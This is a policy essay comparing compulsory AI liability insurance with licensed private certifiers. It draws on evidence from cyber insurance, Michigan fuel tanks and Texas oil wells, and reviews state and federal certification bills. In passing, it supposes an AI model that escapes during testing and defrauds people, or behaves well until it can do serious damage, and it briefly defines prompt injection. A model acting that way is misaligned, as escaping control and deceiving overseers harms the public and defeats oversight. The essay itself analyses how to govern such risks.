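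The two papers are not independent evidence, because they share three authors and some of the same interviews. Woods and colleagues did not try to measure the effect on security, partly because people have an interest in not blaming their own profession. Most of the lawyers denied that companies were less likely to act on spoken advice. Insurance also seems to have helped companies respond to attacks, especially small companies that had no plan and could not have found good investigators quickly. That fits an economic model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, in which insured firms usually do less to prevent a breach but more to contain one.

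### Conditions that work too late

Insurers can still require a safeguard even if they know little about how well it works, but many check whether it is in place only after an attack. International Control Services (ICS), the manufacturer that lost its Travelers policy over a false answer about multi-factor authentication, had apparently suffered another ransomware attack within the previous two years, according to Reed Smith. So it had good reason to take the question seriously, yet the server the attackers targeted did not have multi-factor authentication.

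Insurance Journal described the lawsuit as probably one of the first of its kind. It cost Travelers little, because each side paid its own legal fees and Travelers owed nothing on the policy. An insurer that can cancel a policy after an attack has less reason to pay for checks beforehand. The threat of cancellation would still improve security if companies expected to be caught and acted on that expectation, but much of the advice that followed was about paperwork. Lockton told its clients to fill in applications very carefully, and H-ISAC (2022), a security organization for the health sector, warned its members to be careful about how they bought insurance. A company can follow that advice by admitting it lacks the safeguard, and its security then improves only if insurers refuse to cover it until it adds the safeguard.

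The City of Hamilton in Ontario was denied a claim under the same condition after a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its policy did not cover losses whose root cause was the absence of multi-factor authentication, according to Global News (2025). The city had not finished installing it, and the insurer refused to pay. An outside reviewer hired by the city found that the refusal matched the policy, as CP24 (2025) reported. Recovery had cost 18.3 million Canadian dollars by July 2025, more than $14 million of it for outside experts. The claim was for only $5 million, according to CHCH, a local television station, so even if the insurer had paid it in full, taxpayers would have covered almost three-quarters of the recovery cost.

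Hamilton's exclusion was narrower than the remedy Travelers used because it applied only when the missing safeguard had caused the loss. In both cases the insurer saved money, but the safeguard was not in place at the time of the attack. These cases can't show how many other companies installed the safeguard in time because an insurer had asked.

### The evidence that cyber insurance improved

Most of the interviews with lawyers and insurers took place between 2020 and early 2022, when insurers were only starting to react to their ransomware losses. More insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication after an attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, the largest US oil pipeline, in May 2021, according to JD Supra (2022). Trout says insurers have since reached a consensus on requiring it, along with endpoint detection, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack.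 He also says insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from technology startups and cloud providers, instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. If so, they might catch some false answers on the questionnaire before an attack.

Some of the interviews had already suggested this. One underwriter told Schwarcz and colleagues that an insurer had drafted a policy requiring customers to hand over every report by an outside investigator. Another insurer talked with customers after paying their claims, when they no longer had to fear that it would refuse to pay. Many still said little, and the insurer sometimes declined to renew their policies.

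It is harder to show that the new demands reduced attacks. Trout points out that insurers have brought their loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, under control, but a loss ratio can fall without any improvement in security. If an insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $130 million in claims doubles its prices and keeps the same customers, its loss ratio drops from 130% to 65% even if attackers do as much damage as before. Insurers did raise prices steeply, and policies covered less, according to Dark Reading's *Breach Response Shift*. The ratios support Trout's claim that crude pricing works well enough to keep insurers profitable, but his article does not compare the number of attacks before and after insurers tightened their requirements.

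Comparing claims directly could also mislead, because companies that use multi-factor authentication may be better run in other ways and have fewer claims whether or not an insurer demands it. Research on car insurance shows how to separate the effect of an insurer's involvement from differences that already existed. Jin and Vasserman, whose study Trout cites, looked at American drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount. The drivers who signed up were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still while the insurer was watching. A similar study of cyber insurance would have to follow the same companies before and after their insurers imposed a requirement, and compare them with similar companies that faced none.

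Other observers see some progress. CSIS argues that while Congress debated cybersecurity for decades, companies' practices depended on what insurers asked for, and insurers' questionnaires became the standard checklist for corporate IT. But it also says the market took about 20 years to mature and never built a reliable way to verify companies' answers. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026), from the Tufts school where Wolff teaches, says insurers gave better advice on safeguards as data on attacks accumulated. It adds that government regulation became more active after the pipeline attack, which makes it harder to credit insurers alone.

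The cyber record therefore supports only a narrower version of the sceptics' claim. Insurers failed for years to reward good security and probably still reward it only roughly. After heavy losses they did agree on a few basic safeguards, but there is no good measure of how much harm those have prevented.

### Which obstacles apply to AI

Each of the four obstacles has a part that belongs to cyber insurance and a part that also applies to AI.

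| Obstacle | Mostly specific to cyber | Also applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly every loss comes from an attacker who adapts to defenses | Companies hide incidents, and fast-changing technology makes old records less useful |
| Assessment | Large company networks with many forgotten accounts and settings | Questionnaires miss how safeguards work in practice, and customers resist closer checks |
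| Best practice | Lawyers run most investigations of breaches | Little agreement on which safeguards work |
| Catastrophe | Many companies share an operating system or cloud provider | Many companies share the same few AI models |

The lack of data should trouble AI insurers less in some areas than in others. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could price the risk of self-driving car crashes, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide. They also mention that a few insurers have guaranteed the performance of AI systems in narrow uses for years. They are much more doubtful about chatbots that give bad advice or AI agents that send money to the wrong account, because a company can keep such mistakes private. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the victim and the insurer may never find out that AI was involved.

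Many AI failures are accidents, with no attacker adapting to get past a safeguard. Trout adds that an insurer can test a live AI system cheaply, without waiting for a loss, which was never possible with a nuclear plant. Schwarcz and Wolff answer that AI changes too quickly for past results to help much outside narrow uses. Both sides agree that the speed of change is a serious problem but disagree about whether repeated testing can keep up, which depends on what insurers can measure.

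Of the problems cyber insurers faced, the difficulty of assessing risk probably carries over to AI most fully. An AI developer's safety depends on how it trains, tests and monitors its models, and a questionnaire would capture this no better than it captures a company's security settings. Cyber insurers' staff could also specialize because cyber risk had its own policy. AI losses fall under many kinds of policy, from general liability to cyber, so Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to build expertise more slowly.

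They may overstate the uncertainty about best practice. They cite a 2025 IBM survey as evidence that companies struggle to secure AI. In that survey, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. Access controls are an old and well-understood precaution, so an insurer could require them now, much as cyber insurers came to require multi-factor authentication. They would not stop a model from behaving dangerously for authorized users, and there is much less agreement on how to prevent that.

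Lawyers are central to breach investigations partly because of American court rules. Woods and colleagues heard that lawyers are less central outside the United States, though only from anecdotes. But the incentive to keep evidence out of writing exists wherever victims have to prove fault and an insurer pays the damages. An AI developer that investigates an accident creates evidence about its own testing, so its insurer would have the same incentive. The obstacle of catastrophic losses also applies to AI, since a fault in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of companies at once.

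Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI incidents and carry out tests and audits, instead of relying on liability. They praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which makes large AI companies disclose their risks and safeguards but caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. They admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. They argue for acting early by pointing to cybersecurity, where Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks until 2022, ten years after officials met in Washington to discuss how insurers could do the job.

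Trout also supports disclosure rules, arguing that once the law forced companies to report breaches, insurers had less to gain from hiding them and put more effort into preventing harm. That would make reporting laws a way to repair regulation by insurance, while Schwarcz and Wolff see them mainly as a replacement for it.

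## The case for compulsory insurance

Better reporting would help insurers but would not make any AI company buy a policy. Supporters of compulsory insurance think the law has to require it, because the firms that could cause the largest losses gain the least from insuring against them. The hypothetical developer, for example, would pay $15 million a year for full cover and the safety measure, but expects to lose only $2 million a year without them.

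In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), who teaches law at the University of Houston, accepts that some AI companies already buy cover for their agents' mistakes, but doesn't expect companies to insure against catastrophes that would bankrupt them anyway. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has also called for compulsory liability insurance. His expertise bears more on how dangerous AI may become than on whether insurers can price the danger.

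According to *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, a study of underground fuel tanks, a small firm can escape a fine by going bankrupt, and firms ignore safety rules when an agency has too few inspectors to visit them all. An insurance requirement is easier to enforce because the agency only has to ask for proof of cover.

The biggest AI companies may want more insurance than they can find. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that they are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial reason to talk up demand, but if he is right, a legal requirement to insure would work only if it also led insurers to offer more cover.

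### Weil's required minimum

Under Weil's proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of cover for AI developers, which could vary with circumstances. It would check that insurers were solvent and treated customers properly, but it would not have to judge which AI models were safe. Insurers would do that, using their own specialists or outside evaluators, and would write safety requirements into their policies. Weil prefers insurers to licensed private certifiers because an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims.

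Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole business. The insurer would set the premium from facts it could observe before any loss, such as how much computing power the developer used to train its models, how they did on safety tests and how widely customers used them. The policy would cover ordinary updates, but after a major change the insurer would reassess the risk and set new terms, a process known as re-underwriting. His examples of major changes are a new training run at the frontier, a model with abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated, and a decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Workers' compensation insurers already do something similar when they estimate an employer's payroll at the start of the year and correct the premium at the end.

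Publishing a model's weights is a difficult case for a yearly policy because the developer cannot recall them, so the danger may outlast the policy and the insurer's power to set conditions. The insurer would therefore have to re-underwrite before the release, but Weil does not say whether the developer would have to wait for the insurer's approval.

He also gives no figure for the minimum. A requirement of $50 million would guarantee some money for victims, but the hypothetical developer would adopt its safety measure only if the requirement were more than ten times as large.

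Weil does not expect premiums to reflect the most extreme risks, because a disaster on that scale would bankrupt the insurer too. He would make insurers disclose their assessments of those risks and hold them liable for false ones. He also argues that ordinary precautions help against extreme dangers, and cites a July 2026 security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The breach exposed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, which he says would also occur in the worst scenarios. This overlap is plausible for computer security but less certain for a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage, since such a model might cause no insured losses beforehand.

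### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout also supports compulsory insurance, but he thinks racing and overconfidence distort the leading companies' choices more than a lack of money does. His intuition is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would probably not behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The companies have grown since he wrote in 2025. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that relies on news reports. But the company had also committed at least $518 billion to computing, about 80% of it in contracts it could not cancel, so its high valuation does not guarantee that cash will be available for victims.

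The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If the only problem were that developers could not pay, a developer could solve it by putting enough money into its own captive insurer. If developers are taking too much risk because they are racing, someone outside the company has to be able to say no. Trout would therefore bar pure captives, which insure only their parent company. He compares two versions of a mandate:

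| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Cover required | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
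| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including a captive | Insurers with a strong financial rating, but no pure captives |

He expects the broad version to achieve little. Several insurers would compete for customers and claims data, which would keep prices low, and most would wait for losses instead of studying the risk in advance. Each would spread its staff over many small policies. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through their captives (insurers they own). Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If it didn't, one insider told him, they might at best set up a working group on catastrophic risk and at worst give the job to someone already busy.

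Cover for the narrow version would be scarce and expensive. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects nobody to sell limits above $500 million.

He proposes encouraging the leading developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government would threaten to make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares risks no insurer wants to cover alone. He expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses. Either would probably have a monopoly, so it would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, which would help with the shortage of expertise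 outside the AI companies.

Dattani (2026) made a similar proposal in September in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual he proposed would enforce standards, organize peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. He co-founded the company that employs Trout, so the two proposals are not independent.

A mutual insurer's weakness is that AI developers would own the body that polices them. The nuclear industry's safety institute, whose inspections inform the premiums charged by the industry's mutual insurer, once got a plant's top executives removed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. That worked because the regulator could close the plant, and no US agency has comparable power over AI developers.

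Weil relies on competition among insurers to keep prices accurate, while Trout expects it to push them too low in a new market. Some cyber insurers had to double or triple their premiums after 2019, which supports Trout's view. But a monopoly could charge too much or insist on a useless rule, with no rival to expose the mistake.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Economists have rarely been able to observe what happens when one state changes its insurance rules and its neighbors don't, and underground fuel tanks are one of the best cases. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required tank owners, mostly gas stations, to show they could pay for a leak, with at least $1 million of cover per incident. Private cover was scarce and expensive at the time, and the stations protested, so many states set up public funds that met the requirement. Owners typically paid about $100 a tank each year, however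 old the tank was, and most of the funds' money came from gasoline taxes.

By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the two states and Indiana, which also kept its fund, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

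The private insurers based their premiums on risk. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy, but the savings on premiums were worth over $5,300 across 30 years. For a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, one insurer refused cover and two others asked for $3,800 and $5,610, several times what they charged for new fiberglass tanks.

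| State | Cover from mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because new federal technical standards were taking effect, but they fell furthest in Michigan. Its annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than the Illinois rate did. Across Michigan's 26,000 or so sites, that meant roughly 400 fewer leaks a year and 3,200 fewer over eight years, which saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

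This estimate assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have dropped by as many leaks per 100 sites as the Illinois rate. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so its rate had more room to drop. If it had instead dropped by the same percentage as in Illinois, it would have reached about 3.5, and the change in insurance would account for about 2,000 fewer leaks, which is still a large effect. Michigan's rate was also higher than that of Illinois through 1995 but lower in most years afterwards, which would not be expected if Michigan were simply catching up.

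Owners with private cover might have failed to report leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because inspectors check the ground when an owner removes a tank, the penalty for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day, and an insurer could rescind the policy. They admit that hard data on unreported leaks are lacking. Illinois and Indiana had no installation date for more than half of their tanks. The missing dates make comparisons among the sites still operating less reliable, but they do not affect the count of leaks.

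The new premiums led owners to close or replace the most leak-prone tanks sooner than they would have under a flat fee. The premiums did not drive more stations out of business. Between 1990 and 2003 the share of sites still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois.

The study compares risk-based premiums with flat fees, and it supports the view that pricing makes the difference. It does not compare compulsory insurance with none, because every owner in all three states had to have cover. The result on pricing is encouraging for AI only if insurers can find an indicator of risk as easy to check as a tank's age and walls. Safety test results might serve, but they are much harder to interpret.

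The federal requirement came before private insurers were ready to sell cover, and the states filled the gap with flat-fee funds that gave owners little reason to prevent leaks. If Congress required $2 billion of AI cover that nobody sold, developers would probably ask for a public fund too.

### Oil wells in Texas

Insurance requirements can also change which firms stay in an industry. Many oil and gas wells in the United States belong to small firms that own only one or a few, according to UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. Such a firm can pollute groundwater or abandon a well, then go bankrupt and leave others to pay for the clean-up.

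In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to get private cover for damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. They could meet this requirement by posting a bond, a private company's promise to pay the state if the producer does not clean up. The premium depended on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association. Firms that had relied on bankruptcy to limit their losses would therefore have to change the most to get an affordable price.

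*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and that production may have caused more harm than it was worth. A full premium would likewise end the hypothetical AI product that earned $8 million a year.

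The comparison assumes that no other change in the same period affected only small firms. Large firms were also affected, since they took over some of the small firms' production. A bond requirement can also shut out firms that should have stayed, because arranging a bond has its own costs.

The law also did not end the problem of abandoned wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that taxpayers were increasingly responsible for them, and that the legislature had passed a bill to make operators plug wells inactive for at least 15 years. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that owners of low-value wells were especially likely to transfer them to low-value firms. The transferred wells later produced about as much as others, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. An AI developer could similarly transfer a risky model to a thinly funded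 company, so an insurance mandate would need to apply to any company that takes over the model, as well as to the developer.

Texas offers stronger evidence than Michigan that compulsory cover can force out firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. This was an improvement in Texas because the larger producers had better records. In AI, the same pressure would fall on startups and favor the largest companies. Nobody has shown that larger AI developers are safer, and the breach Weil cites involved one of the largest.

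### Cover follows liability

A mandate gives developers a reason to prevent harm only if courts would make them pay for it. Suppose courts would hold the hypothetical developer liable for 40% of the harm its system might cause. The safety measure would still prevent $15 million of expected harm a year, but it would cut a fair premium by only $6 million, so the developer would not spend $10 million on it. The measure pays for itself only if the developer is liable for at least two-thirds of the harm.

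Trout accepts that insurance will never cover some harms. Firms cannot insure their own deliberate attacks, and courts struggle with harm that spreads thinly over many people or has no clear cause. He has argued elsewhere that the developer alone should be strictly liable, up to a limit, for AI catastrophes that hurt bystanders. Holding a single firm responsible would make the risk easier to price and let insurers concentrate their capacity.

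US law is far from that. The Trump administration is relying on existing liability law instead of new AI safety rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that liability would work better than new rules. But there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or on how careful a developer has to be. The developer and the user both shape what a model does, so each can blame the other. Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

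California has moved away from liability. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which focused on liability, and a year later he signed SB 53, the disclosure law that Schwarcz and Wolff praise. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is 0.1% of the damage from a $1 billion incident. Victims could still sue under ordinary law, but SB 53 neither makes those claims easier to win nor requires insurance.

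The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped victims prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company that lost money because an AI agent shut down its computers would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a victim may win a claim against a company that cannot pay.

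Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to making AI companies strictly liable for everything their products do. Many legal scholars support strict liability because AI decision-making is so opaque that victims could rarely prove negligence. He replies that many victims already have health insurance or similar cover, so the company's liability insurance would often pay for an injury that another policy also covers. Customers would pay for both policies, the company's through higher product prices. Strict liability could make AI safer and still leave them worse off if the extra insurance cost more than the added safety was worth.

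Geistfeld's objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to customers. It is weaker for a catastrophe that harms bystanders, because they did not pay for the product and their own policies may not cover the loss. The objection therefore counts against a broad mandate backed by strict liability for every AI harm, but much less against a narrow mandate.

### Cost, pricing and lobbying

Weil thinks AI developers can afford the premiums, since they raise tens of billions of dollars for computing. He says the system is working if a company has to slow down because it cannot afford cover for what it is doing. He is right only if the premium is close to the expected harm. If insurers charged the hypothetical developer 6% of its $1 billion limit, or $60 million a year, even with the safety measure in place, the developer would drop a product that earned $30 million a year. Yet that product would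 leave society $15 million a year better off, after the cost of the measure and $5 million of expected harm. A mutual would reduce this problem, because it returns surplus premiums to its members in years without a disaster. Smaller developers could also carry less cover, in proportion to their activity, as Trout suggests.

Sceptics also doubt that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites, computer networks and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses. They need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and they can charge more when a system is hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open about their models. Past losses support him in cases where insurers had considered the danger. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but cyber insurers still paid out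 only 32% of that year's premiums in claims. Life insurers, which plan for pandemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19, while property insurers that had overlooked the risk lost heavily.

These figures show that insurers can charge enough in total, but not that they can tell careful customers from careless ones, which the gains in Michigan depended on. Insurers can still require precautions they cannot price, such as the protections Trout suggests against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that an AI system reads.

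A mandate would also give insurers a reason to lobby against wider liability for AI companies. Trout offers three replies. Lawyers for injured people balance insurers' lawyers within bar associations, according to a 1963 law review article. Courts tend to award more when they know a defendant is insured. A study of the state laws that limited lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of the insurance lobby's influence.

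The study is the best of this evidence, but the lobby it examined consisted of many insurers with different customers. His mutual would belong to a handful of AI companies, which would share an interest in paying less for accidents. He relies on strict liability to stop such an insurer from holding down safety standards, but its owners would have the most to gain from blocking a strict liability law.

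## The case for licensed private certifiers

Weil's and Trout's mandates would require AI developers to buy insurance. Supporters of a rival design want the government to license private examiners, which most bills call independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO checks AI systems against safety outcomes that the government sets or approves, and a company that passes gains a legal advantage, such as protection from some lawsuits.

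Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would license several private regulators in each field. Every company would have to choose one but could switch, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on their paper but made joining voluntary. Both proposals assume that private regulators will invent better methods than an agency would, including AI tools that test and monitor other AI systems. Both also come from interested parties, since Clark's company would fall under the rules, as Ball points out, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has since turned his version into a model law.

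### Ball's bargain

In Ball's scheme, a legislature sets up a commission to license private bodies that are technically credible and independent of the industry. A developer can ask one of these bodies for a certificate. The body publishes safety standards, audits the developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate if the developer falls short. The commission also audits the certifiers.

While the certificate lasts, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models cannot sue the developer for damages. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent loses this protection. The developer also stays liable for accidents in its own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during testing and defrauds people. Trout's main example of a catastrophe is similar, so the developer would still be liable for it under Ball's proposal.

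Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will have so many uses that no developer could pay for all the misuse. He also doubts that lawsuits work well. Only about half the money that US defendants pay in such cases reaches victims, and judges and juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards for AI in whichever case arrived first.

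The telephone comparison is imperfect because a developer can refuse a request, while a phone company rarely knows what its callers are saying. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only the developer can take primary responsibility for. A certifier could require that monitoring under his scheme, so the dispute is over whether a certifier or a court should decide how much monitoring is enough. He is also willing to limit the protection, for example to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage.

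### Why a reward might bind more firms than a threat

An agency that relies on fines has to find and prove each violation, while a company that wants a certificate has to open its records and show that it complies, and it loses the certificate's advantage if it stops complying. Ball adds that AI developers need a good reputation to sell to large corporate customers, especially in regulated industries. He thinks an official certificate might be worth far more to them than a standard fine would cost.

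The legal protection and the reputation would attract different firms. Take the hypothetical developer with $100 million of assets and a 2% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident. Suppose every accident would result from customers' misuse, the law makes the developer pay whether or not it was careful, and the certifier requires the $10 million safety measure. Without a certificate, the developer expects to lose $2 million a year (2% of its assets), so protection from lawsuits is worth at most $2 million to it, and it does not seek certification.

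A firm able to pay the full $1 billion would join, because the certificate would remove the $5 million a year in damages it expects to pay even with the measure in place. But it would have adopted the measure anyway, to avoid higher expected damages. On these numbers, the legal protection does not change any firm's precautions.

If the developer's $30 million customer asked for a certificate, the developer would adopt the measure to keep that customer, just as it did when the customer asked for proof of insurance. Ball's argument about reputation is therefore stronger than his argument about liability for poorly funded firms.

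A developer also has little reason to pay for a shield against lawsuits if it does not expect anyone to sue it successfully. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which estimates the cost of bills for Ohio's legislature, expects the state's proposal to affect very few civil cases in the near term.

### What a certificate is worth in law

Only Connecticut has enacted a certification pilot, in its General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would give certified companies more protection. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have given them still more, but Weil reports that it failed. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an IVO.

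| Measure | Status | What a certified company gains | What it loses if certification lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Law; pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | It can use the certificate as evidence when someone sues over injury or property damage | Unclear; the act does not say whether the certificate must have been valid at the time of the injury |
| Ohio House Bill 628 | In a House committee | Courts presume that it is not liable | The presumption, for any later injury |
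| California SB 813 | Failed | A shield from tort liability | The shield depended on meeting the certifier's standards |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | No legal protection from the assessment | A developer without an IVO faces fines of up to $1 million a day |

The two pending bills had made little progress by September 2026. Ohio's bill had three hearings in March and none afterwards, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026). Hadfield and Fathom both testified for it. The federal bill had been with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both bills lapse unless lawmakers pass them before the current sessions end around the new year. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea.

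Connecticut offers the smallest reward. A jury may hear that an IVO had verified the model, but the act does not specify how much weight this should carry. The certificate counts only if the lawsuit concerns a risk that the IVO had approval to check, and it is no help against the state's attorney general. A company can't rely on it if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The state will approve at most five IVOs and has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, when it will have run for little more than a year.

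Ohio's presumption is much stronger. It applies if a licensed IVO had verified the system at the time of the injury and the injury came from a risk that the IVO had checked. To overcome it, the victim must prove that the company did something seriously wrong, beyond ordinary carelessness, and that this conduct caused the injury. Examples include hiding a newly discovered risk or ignoring a required correction. The victim must prove both points with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

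In return, a certified company takes on duties that it could otherwise abandon. Ohio's bill would require an IVO to revoke verification if a company failed to follow its own AI governance policies. A company that broke a safety promise it had made voluntarily would then lose the presumption. No regulator would have to act against the company, but the IVO would have to be willing to act against a paying client.

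The FRONTIER Act relies on the threat of suspension and fines. Its IVO requirement applies only to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. The IVO would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model. A violation that lasted a year could cost a developer $365 million, compared with the $1 million cap in California's disclosure law. But the fines in the bill's assessment rules are for offenses such as failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its findings, so a developer that responded by rejecting a recommendation might not be fined. The government would also have to go to court to collect any fine.

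The federal bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Voluntary schemes such as Connecticut's and Ohio's might survive, since they impose no duty on companies that don't join.

### Choosing and paying one's own examiner

Under all these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its IVO. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to be repaid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities could shop among the agencies for the best rating, and the agencies depended on them for repeat business. The agencies gave high ratings to many securities that then collapsed. They had also underestimated how many mortgages would fail at once, so the way they were paid only partly explains those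 ratings. Still, an IVO would face the same pressure to please its customers, and the competition that Hadfield and Ball rely on would increase it.

A legal shield makes a lenient certifier more harmful. Suppose one certifier requires only a $1 million measure that cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1.9%. The firm that can afford to pay $1 billion in damages has been spending $10 million on the better measure and expecting to pay $5 million in damages. With the easy certificate and a full shield, it would drop the better measure and spend $1 million in total, and expected harm would rise from $5 million to $19 million a year. Weil describes this risk when he says that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield.

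The state bills leave certifiers some room to set lenient rules. Connecticut's act asks each applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) to propose its own definition of acceptable risk, and the state approves or rejects the applicant. Fathom, by contrast, describes these IVOs as checking whether products meet safety standards set by the state. Ohio's bill takes the same approach as Connecticut's. It would also let an IVO change its requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change, so looser rules could take effect before the state had reviewed them.

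Supporters of certifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers choose to have UL test their products and pay for the tests, yet the mark is widely trusted. Weil thinks UL's history supports insurance instead, because UL earned its reputation in the decades when it answered to fire insurers. They backed its founding in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, and they needed an honest assessment of electricity because they paid when buildings burned.

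Weil argues that UL has stayed honest under its present arrangement because the people who buy an appliance are usually the people it could hurt. Buyers want a mark they can trust, so manufacturers pay for serious tests. But much of the danger from advanced AI falls on bystanders. Insurers can help protect them, as they do with cars. Pedestrians don't choose the cars that hit them, but insurers pay for their injuries, and the insurers' own institute rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

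The contrast with UL is only partial, since a faulty appliance can also burn down a neighbor's house. Many AI failures hurt the customer, as when a chatbot gives a business bad advice, and for those a paid certifier could work much as UL does. Weil's objection is strongest for harm to bystanders. A customer who plans to misuse a model, for instance, will not pay more for a strict certificate. Ball's shield covers harm to bystanders because it blocks lawsuits by people whom a customer has injured.

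### What a certifier stands to lose

Ball anticipated the danger of lenient certifiers. Under the proposal, if the commission revokes a certifier's license, every company that the certifier approved loses its protection from lawsuits. Careful companies therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers, since another client's accident could lead to the loss of their own protection. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt to use if one certifier comes to serve most of the industry, because revocation would expose all the leading developers to lawsuits at once.

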